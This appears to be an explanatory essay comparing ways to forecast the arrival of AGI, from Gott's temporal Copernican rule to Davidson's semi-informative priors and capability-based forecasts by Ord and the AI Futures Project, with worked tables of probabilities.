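The table applies the rule to each choice. The rows that count papers or computing capacity assume that the total so far grows at the same percentage rate as the yearly or quarterly additions and will keep growing at that rate.

| What the forecaster counts | Age or doubling time | Chance of AGI within ten years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 years old | 0.005% | about the year 202,000 |
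| Years since 1956 | 70 years old | 12.5% | 2096 |
| Years since 2000 | 26 years old | 28% | 2052 |
| Years since 2012 | 14 years old | 42% | 2040 |
| AI publications | doubles every 8.2 years | 57% | early 2035 |
| Research output, at Turchin's rate | doubles every 5 years | 75% | end of 2031 |
| Machine-learning papers | doubles every 4.2 years | 81% | early 2031 |
| AI computing capacity | doubles every 9 months | 99.99% | autumn 2027 |

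This is the reference-class problem again, with answers ranging from almost no chance to near certainty. The last rows also depend on growth continuing, which is doubtful. AI publications grew by only 6.3 per cent in 2024, and at that rate the ten-year chance in the fifth row would be 46 per cent. Epoch AI's figure for growth in computing capacity is already well below the sixfold increase of 2023.

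### Years or research?

Some people count from the origin of the species, as the first row of the table does. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the writer Freddie deBoer argues that we should not expect to live in the most important period of human history. A life of 100 years is one three-thousandth of the 300,000 years that he conservatively allows our species.

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the right unit depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes fall evenly across calendar time, so deBoer is right about them. Great playwrights are spread across all the people who have ever lived, about 7 per cent of whom are alive now. Inventions are spread across technical and economic progress, and Alexander guesses that about 15 per cent of that progress has happened during deBoer's lifetime. On this view AGI is an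 invention, so a forecaster should count research or something like it instead of years. Nobody was trying to build a thinking machine 100,000 years ago, so those years are no evidence of how hard it is.

The record so far favours counting years rather than research, though. At the growth rates Turchin quoted, yearly research output rose at least 216-fold between 1965 and 2010. If the total rose as much, someone who applied the rule to research in 1965 would have given at most one chance in 216 that AGI would still not exist in 2010. Counting years since 1956 instead would have given one chance in six. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could make it in this form if AGI had arrived in 1990. But it suggests that a paper published in 2010 did less to bring AGI closer than one published in 1965.

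Several people in these discussions suggested why this might be so. One commenter on the 2015 post wrote that the early field had "a lot of low-hanging fruit", and another wrote that newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute. Turchin also accepted in his 2021 paper that new ideas bring diminishing returns, since nobody can read all the papers or test all the ideas.

One way to allow for diminishing returns is to count each doubling of research as an equal step. Alexander does something similar when he measures economic progress by the logarithm of world output. If research has doubled every five years since 1956, it has doubled 14 times and will double twice more in the next ten years. The rule then gives AGI a 2/16, or 12.5 per cent, chance of arriving in that time. Counting calendar years gives the same figure, because steady exponential growth produces doublings at a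 steady rate. So a forecaster who agrees with Alexander that research is what matters can still get either 12.5 or 75 per cent, depending on whether each doubling or each paper counts equally.

### A median that moves away

If we count from 1956, Gott's rule gave a median date for AGI of 1996 when applied in 1976, and of 2044 when applied in 2000. At the end of 2026 it gives 2096, and if AGI has not arrived by 2036, it will then give 2116. The median date moves two years later for each year that passes without AGI.

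This looks like a forecaster who keeps postponing a failed prediction, but it is consistent with ordinary updating, as the visitor's second look at the geyser was. In 2026 the rule gives an even chance of AGI by 2096. There is a 12.5 per cent chance that it arrives within the first ten years. If it doesn't, the wait will be 80 years old in 2036, and the chance that it ends in the 60 years to 2096 will be 60/140, or 43 per cent. The average of the two outcomes is

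0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.43 = 0.5,

which is the chance the forecaster started with. The median moves later only if AGI fails to arrive, and the forecaster has already allowed for that.

The rule's forecasts can be consistent and still give no warning that AGI is close. Under the rule, the chance of AGI in the coming year was 9 per cent at the end of 1966 and is 1.4 per cent at the end of 2026. It falls every year, so if AGI arrives in 2030, the rule will have given that year a lower chance than any year before it. Applying the rule to the amount of research instead of the number of years doesn't solve this problem. If research doubles every five years, the chance is about 13 per cent every year and the median forecast is always five years away, as it would have been in 1965.

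### Why people ask now

One of the flaws Turchin mentioned in his 2015 forecast was that he was not observing AI research at a random moment. Many more people ask about AGI in 2026 than did in 1990, because progress has been fast. In his 2021 paper, Turchin uses this to argue for an early date. Carter proposed anthropic reasoning, which includes the doomsday argument, in 1973, and it became popular in the 1990s. Turchin estimates that interest in it doubles every five to ten years. Someone who uses it to ask about AGI is therefore more likely to be near the end of the wait than near the beginning, and Turchin infers that AGI, or some other global catastrophe, will come in the 2020s.

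The argument works only if interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, and interest in AI has risen and fallen before. A commenter on Turchin's post pointed out that the quick breakthroughs of the field's early years made people too optimistic. Anyone who asked the question then was near the start of the wait.

If interest rises steadily from nothing in 1956 to a peak when AGI arrives, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 1 − (70/80)², or 23 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if interest is constant. If it falls steadily from a peak in 1956 to nothing when AGI arrives, the chance is only 1.6 per cent. Nobody can tell which pattern is right until AGI arrives.

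Caves would reject all three figures, because the forecaster knows how long the wait has already lasted. Caves's version of the temporal Copernican principle also requires that a thing's duration not depend on when it started, and AI research does not meet that condition. If people had started trying to build AGI in 1856, without electronic computers, they would surely have waited much longer than those who started in 1956.

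### What ends, if not the wait

A commenter proposed a more careful reading of Turchin's near certainty of AGI by 2035, as a 95 per cent chance that the exponential growth of human AI research will have stopped by then. AGI might stop it, but researchers might also decide that AGI is impossible, find something more exciting to work on or run out of resources. Another participant added that humanity might become extinct first.

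Counting years has the same problem, as Weatherson's example of the two plays shows. The years without AGI and the period in which people do AI research without having achieved AGI both began in 1956. The first ends only when AGI arrives, while the second also ends if people give up. The rule gives each a 12.5 per cent chance of ending within ten years, which leaves no chance that people will give up in that time.

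A forecaster who wants to allow for people giving up has to decide whether the rule applies to the years without AGI or to the period of research. If it applies to the period of research, and AGI and giving up are equally likely to end that period, the chance of AGI within ten years falls to about 6 per cent. The forecaster can't infer from the age of the research whether the two endings are equally likely.

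Another commenter doubted that the rule works for things that do not yet exist, and asked whether it would also imply a 75 per cent chance that someone will solve the problems of the EmDrive, a proposed engine that needs no propellant, by 2057. The reply on the forum was that the method works when people are clearly trying to create something physically possible. The EmDrive may not be physically possible. AGI probably meets both conditions, since human brains already do the tasks in question, but the forecaster still has to judge what is possible before using the rule.

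Gott's rule also leaves out the possibility that AGI never arrives, but Ord's hazard-rate model can include it. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 10 per cent chance that AGI was impossible and thought that, if it was possible, its yearly chance of arriving was equally likely to be anything from zero to one in ten. After 70 years without AGI, that forecaster would give a 44 per cent chance that it is impossible and a 7 per cent chance that it arrives within the next ten years, compared with 12.5 per cent under Gott's rule. The same effect made the Brewers look incapable of winning a title under Haldane's rule. The calculation uses only the length of the wait, so it does not account for how much closer machines have come to doing what people do.

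### What the age leaves out

The most damaging objection is the one Caves made with his dogs. Gott's rule would give the same 12.5 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years even if the computers of 2026 could do no more than those of 1956. A forecaster who relied on it would have to ignore 70 years of results, including everything that has persuaded Huang that AGI is already here.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that AI systems repeatedly go from a weak score on a benchmark to a nearly perfect one, but that nobody knows how many more benchmarks lie between present systems and AGI. There might be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. He adds that recent leaps have come mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt during training. An AI learning to run a café at a profit has no such check, and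 would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

The supply of computing power is also uncertain. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Ord points out that some of the earlier growth came from companies spending more and switching existing chip production to AI, neither of which can continue for ever. He also thinks that the United States and China might agree not to build superintelligence, and such an agreement could delay AGI too, depending on where it set the limit.

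Forecasters can disagree about what these facts imply and still agree that they matter more than the date of a workshop in 1956. Alexander illustrates this with a newborn baby, who has a 0.05 per cent chance of being in Los Angeles. He writes that you should forget that number if you can see the Hollywood sign from the window of the maternity ward. Ord's median for AI that could at least double the pace of scientific progress is 2038, 58 years earlier than the rule's median for AGI.

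The rule could still give forecasters a starting probability before they look at the systems themselves. Even then, they need some idea of how hard AGI is to build, which the rule leaves out. Davidson's prior includes an estimate of this difficulty, and takes into account the time, researchers and computing power used so far.

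## Davidson's 2021 prior for AGI: adding an initial expectation to the rule

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain date. He first tries Laplace's rule of succession, whose forecasts nearly match those of Gott's rule, but rejects it because it implies that AGI was likely to arrive almost as soon as research began. He fixes this by adding an estimate of how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it.

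### What Laplace's rule implies about 1956

If each year of research is a trial, 64 trials had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and so does Gott's rule, since 16/(64 + 16) is one fifth.

Laplace's rule gives implausible forecasts for the early years of AI, even though a 20 per cent chance of AGI over 16 years sounds reasonable. In 1956, before any trials, it would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year, a 91 per cent chance within ten years, and a more than 98 per cent chance by 2020. Gott's rule does no better, because it gives something that has only just begun almost no chance of lasting. Laplace's early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI within ten years is 83 per cent, and with one-month trials it is 99 per cent.

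Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived yet. Davidson points out that people in 1956 had another reason, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who ignores this starts far too optimistic, and is still too optimistic after 64 years without AGI. Davidson compares this mistake to predicting that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We know that most buildings last much longer, so this one's age is very little evidence of how long it will stand.

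In the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson (2021) answered commenter Nuno Sempere's defence of Laplace's rule. Sempere noted that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were themselves very optimistic and thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. Davidson doubted that they would have put the chance of AGI within a decade above 90 per cent, and thought they would have been wrong to. Sempere also calculated that the length of a trial eventually stops mattering. If we assume no AGI until 2028, yearly and daily trials both give about a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson agreed, but replied that this happens only after so many years that, by Laplace's rule, AGI should almost certainly exist already.

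### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's model of repeated trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. He identifies four choices in it that a forecaster could make differently.

The start date and the definition of a trial determine how many trials have failed. The start date is the time before which the absence of AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of building it later. Davidson mostly uses 1956. A trial can be a calendar year, as in Laplace's calculation, or some amount of research or computing power.

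The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it to one half. Davidson prefers one in 300 when each trial is a calendar year, and considers the first-trial probability the most important input because its plausible values differ widely.

The last input, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly the forecaster loses confidence as trials fail. Laplace's formula works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. One imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures give a first-trial probability of one in 300. In general, if the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

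1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of one in 100 and then sees 100 years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance falls to one in 200. With ten it falls only to one in 110, and with a tenth of one it falls to one in 1,100. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable because a century of failure is somewhat surprising if the yearly chance is one in 100, so it should lower the estimate noticeably, but not by a factor of 11. He favours between 0.5 and one virtual success, and uses one for most of his calculations.

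### Gott's rule with years added to the age

With one virtual success and yearly trials, the chance of AGI in the next year after *t* years without it is 1/(*N* + *t*). The chance that the wait continues is therefore (*N* + *t* − 1)/(*N* + *t*). To find the chance that it continues for *z* more years, multiply *z* fractions of this kind, with *t* rising by one each time. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. Writing *c* for *N* − 1 gives

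P(no AGI for *z* more years | none in *t* years) = (*t* + *c*)/(*t* + *c* + *z*).

This is Gott's rule with *c* years added to the age. Laplace's rule is the case where *c* is 1. *c* is also the median wait the forecaster expected at the start, because setting *t* to 0 and *z* to *c* gives one half. A first-trial probability of one in 300 makes *c* 299, so a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of taking longer than 299 years.

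For the 16 years after 2020, *t* is 64 and *c* is 299, so the chance of AGI is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, which matches Davidson's figure. The next table starts from the end of 2026, when *t* is 70. Its last column gives the ten-year chance for a field just beginning, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of the 70 years without AGI.

| First-trial probability | Years added (*c*) | Even chance of AGI by | Chance within ten years | Same chance with no years elapsed |
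|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 0 | 2096 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 2097 | 12.3% | 91% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 2195 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2395 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 3095 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Under Gott's rule the elapsed years determine the whole forecast. With an initial chance of one in 300 a year, they lower the ten-year chance by about half a percentage point, and at one in 1,000 they have almost no effect. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 must be relying on a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take many centuries, because the decades of failure cannot justify that figure.

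Adding *c* also breaks scale invariance, under which a wait has the same chance of doubling at any age. With *c* at 299, the chance of success is 0.3 per cent in the next year after one year of failure, and 8.4 per cent in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Jaynes's argument for the 1/*T* prior no longer applies, because the forecaster now has a timescale in mind.

Turchin commented under the forum post that he had expected to find Gott's equation there. The two rules converge only when *t* is much larger than *c*. Davidson accepts the reasoning behind "another *Y* years" for things that have lasted far longer than anyone expected. With *c* at 299, the time spent waiting for AGI will not even equal the initial expectation until 2255.

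Choosing *c* has the same effect as moving the start date. A forecaster who begins in 1956 with a first-trial probability of one in 300 makes the same forecasts as someone who applies Gott's rule to a search for AGI that began in 1657. The forecaster is still free to choose an age, but does so by setting a number that evidence about other technologies can inform, instead of picking an arbitrary date.

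### Four groups of comparable cases

To estimate the first-trial probability, Davidson looks at four reference classes. He calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
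| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Ten candidates, of which he expects fewer than one to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one in 170 solved in each year of research | About 1/170 | Least |

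The first class is a reason not to set the chance too low, because scientific fields have often achieved very ambitious aims. The next two are reasons not to set it too high, because only two past developments seem comparable to AGI in their effects, and a rule that made AGI likely would also imply many other great inventions. Davidson puts the chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, with a best guess of one in 300. That best guess gives AGI a 25 per cent chance within the first century of research.

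Davidson's most relevant class contains only fields that succeeded, a selection effect he allows for in the conservative reading. If a forecaster ignored this effect and took 75 years as the median, *c* would be 75 and the ten-year chance from the end of 2026 would be 6.5 per cent, still only about half of what Gott's rule gives.

Sempere suspected that Davidson was counting the same evidence twice. We may think of AGI as highly ambitious partly because 65 years of research failed to produce it. If so, a low first-trial probability already reflects those failures, and updating on them again makes the forecast too low. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate almost all labour. He conceded that knowing about the failures might still have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative.

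A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected to the first-trial probability, arguing that building AGI has no clear-cut first trial and that it makes no sense to give one a probability that also affects all later trials. The objection is strongest if we take the trials literally, since nobody made a complete attempt at AGI in 1957. Davidson answers it in an appendix by treating the formula as a way to spread probability over the total time that AGI might take. A forecaster can then set *c* directly by asking how long AGI looked likely to take, without considering a first trial.

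### Start dates matter less

One of the worst faults of Gott's rule for AGI is that its forecasts vary greatly with the start date. Adding an initial expectation makes them vary considerably less. The table shows the chance of AGI within ten years of the end of 2026.

| Counting from | Gott's rule | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
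| 1956 | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 28% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 42% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

Davidson includes 1650 because philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols around then, and 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable at that time. Between 1956 and 2012, Gott's forecast more than triples, while the forecast in the last column rises by half a percentage point.

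Very early start dates are still a problem. People have always tried to save themselves work, so a critic might count from 5000 BC, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 0.2 per cent whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson therefore weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, because far less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of one in 300, this makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 3 per cent.

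Using half a virtual success instead of one also makes little difference to his central estimate, which falls from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent. The choice matters more for very long waits. With half a virtual success, something that has far outlasted expectations has a median remaining life of three times its present age, as under Taleb's random drift.

### Counting research and computing power

Counting calendar years ignores how fast AI research has grown. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He rejects counting each year of one researcher's work equally, much as Turchin counted papers, partly because the yearly chance would stay the same even after a million years of failure. Equal counting would also concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, which does not suit someone deeply unsure how hard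 AGI is.

Under Davidson's definition of a trial, steady exponential growth in research produces the same number of trials every year. He assumes that the fields in his reference classes typically grow 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimates that AI research grows about 11 per cent a year, so each year of it contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

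Let *r* be this ratio. The forecaster multiplies both the elapsed years and the future years by *r*, so the chance that the wait continues is (*rt* + *c*)/(*rt* + *c* + *rz*). Dividing everything by *r* gives

(*t* + *c*/*r*)/(*t* + *c*/*r* + *z*).

Fast growth therefore lowers *c* without changing the rest of the formula. At 11 per cent growth, *c* falls from 299 to about 120, and the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 rises from 4.2 to 8 per cent, which is Davidson's central estimate for this definition. The chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026 is 5 per cent. If the 18 per cent growth in machine-learning papers is a better measure, *c* falls to 76 and this ten-year chance rises to 6.4 per cent.

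*c*/*r* cannot fall below zero, however large *r* becomes. If research began in 1956 and there is one virtual success, the highest forecast that steady growth allows is therefore the 12.5 per cent that Gott's rule gives.

Defining trials by computing power can raise the forecast above this ceiling, because computing power has not grown steadily. Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Spending on the largest systems began rising very quickly around 2012, so he expected unusually many trials between 2020 and 2036. To convert between research and computing power, he used an OpenAI finding about ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score 44-fold, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort doubled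 about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

With a first-trial probability of one in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 per cent if the most expensive system by then costs $100 million to train, and 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion. Davidson also tried estimates based on biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs in 30 years or that all animal brains performed during evolution. Including these raised his central figure to 15 per cent.

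### The combined forecast

| Definition of a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central estimate in the last row starts with a 30 per cent weight on each of the three definitions and 10 per cent on the possibility that AGI can never exist. Davidson then reduces the weight on versions of the model that made AGI likely by 2020, because it had not arrived by then. The same mixture gives AGI a 20 per cent chance by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35 per cent. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the forecast reaches 10 per cent in about 2044 and 50 per cent some time after 2100.

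The allowance for impossibility works much better here than it did with Laplace's or Ord's assumptions. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and counts each calendar year as a trial. After the 64 failures to 2020, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 67 per cent if the first-trial probability is one in ten, but only to 29 per cent if it is one in 100 and 23 per cent if it is one in 300. So a forecaster who starts out more optimistic about AGI ends up more convinced that it is impossible. As a result, the chance of AGI by 2036 is lower with a first-trial probability of one in ten (5.9 per cent) than with one in 100 (6.3 per cent). Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below one in 20.

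Davidson acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition and that other people would have chosen different reference classes, and he does not think his figures are meaningful beyond one significant digit. According to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the model also leaves out how good current AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. Davidson excluded this evidence on purpose because he wanted a starting point that a forecaster could then adjust.

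In 2021 Davidson thought that a forecaster might be able to rule out AGI for the next few years by looking at existing systems. He calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. There was none by his definition, so his model gives 4.6 per cent for 2026 to 2036.

Another of Davidson's calculations shows how much a little knowledge of the remaining work could change the forecast. Suppose that AGI consists of several independent abilities, that people have tried to achieve each of them since 1956, and that Laplace's rule applies to each. If one ability is still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 per cent. If two are missing, it is 4 per cent, and if three are missing, it is 0.8 per cent. The number of years without AGI is the same in all three cases, but the forecast depends on Ord's question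 of how many layers of ability remain.

### Forecasts that use the state of AI

Forecasters in 2026 mostly start from what AI systems can do, as Ord did for his median of 2038. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts for the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts that an "automated coder" will come before AGI. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

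The group estimates its date in three ways, using the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up software engineers. None of these methods uses the number of years since 1956. The group prefers the speed-up method, which needs only three numbers in its simplest version. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

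The first of these numbers is very uncertain. A study by the research group METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four. The next table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and varies the first.

| Present speed-up | Doublings of the gain needed | Time until an automated coder |
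|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 2 times | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 times | 2.7 | 13 months |

Even the most pessimistic row gives less than four years. The exponential trend may not last, and the forecasters adjust their model's output for this. One of them lowered the chance of an automated coder from 70 to 60 per cent by January 2030, and from nearly 90 to 80 per cent by January 2035. All three assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows, so a pause or a new law would delay the date. These inputs are as subjective as Davidson's, but forecasters can measure the speed-up again next year and correct them. Another year without AGI would change Davidson's yearly chance of AGI only from one in 370 to one in 371.

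Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive during the present American presidential term, a 35 per cent chance for the next term and a 13 per cent chance for the one after that, which ends in January 2037. Together these make 76 per cent over almost exactly the ten years that the earlier tables cover.

| Forecast | Main evidence | Chance by about the end of 2036 |
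|---|---|---|
| Rule with *c* = 299 | Years since 1956 and comparable technologies | 2.6% |
| Davidson's combined model, given no AGI by 2025 | The same, plus growth in research and computing power | 4.6% |
| Gott's rule | Years since 1956 | 12.5% |
| Ord | Progress of AI systems, with wide uncertainty | A little under 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Measured progress of AI systems | 76% |

Davidson's milestone is the strictest, because his AGI must be able to do virtually every cognitive task and cost no more than a human. Someone could expect AI to double the pace of science, which is one of Ord's thresholds, well before it meets that standard. This difference might account for some of the gap between 4.6 and 76 per cent, but hardly for most of it.

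The rest comes from evidence that Davidson left out. With *c* at 299, the formula gives odds of 10 to 369 for AGI within ten years of the end of 2026. To move from those odds to an even chance, a forecaster must think that the current abilities of AI systems are about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive in that period as if it won't. Without the 70 years of failure, the starting odds would be 10 to 299, and the evidence would need to be only about 30 times as likely.
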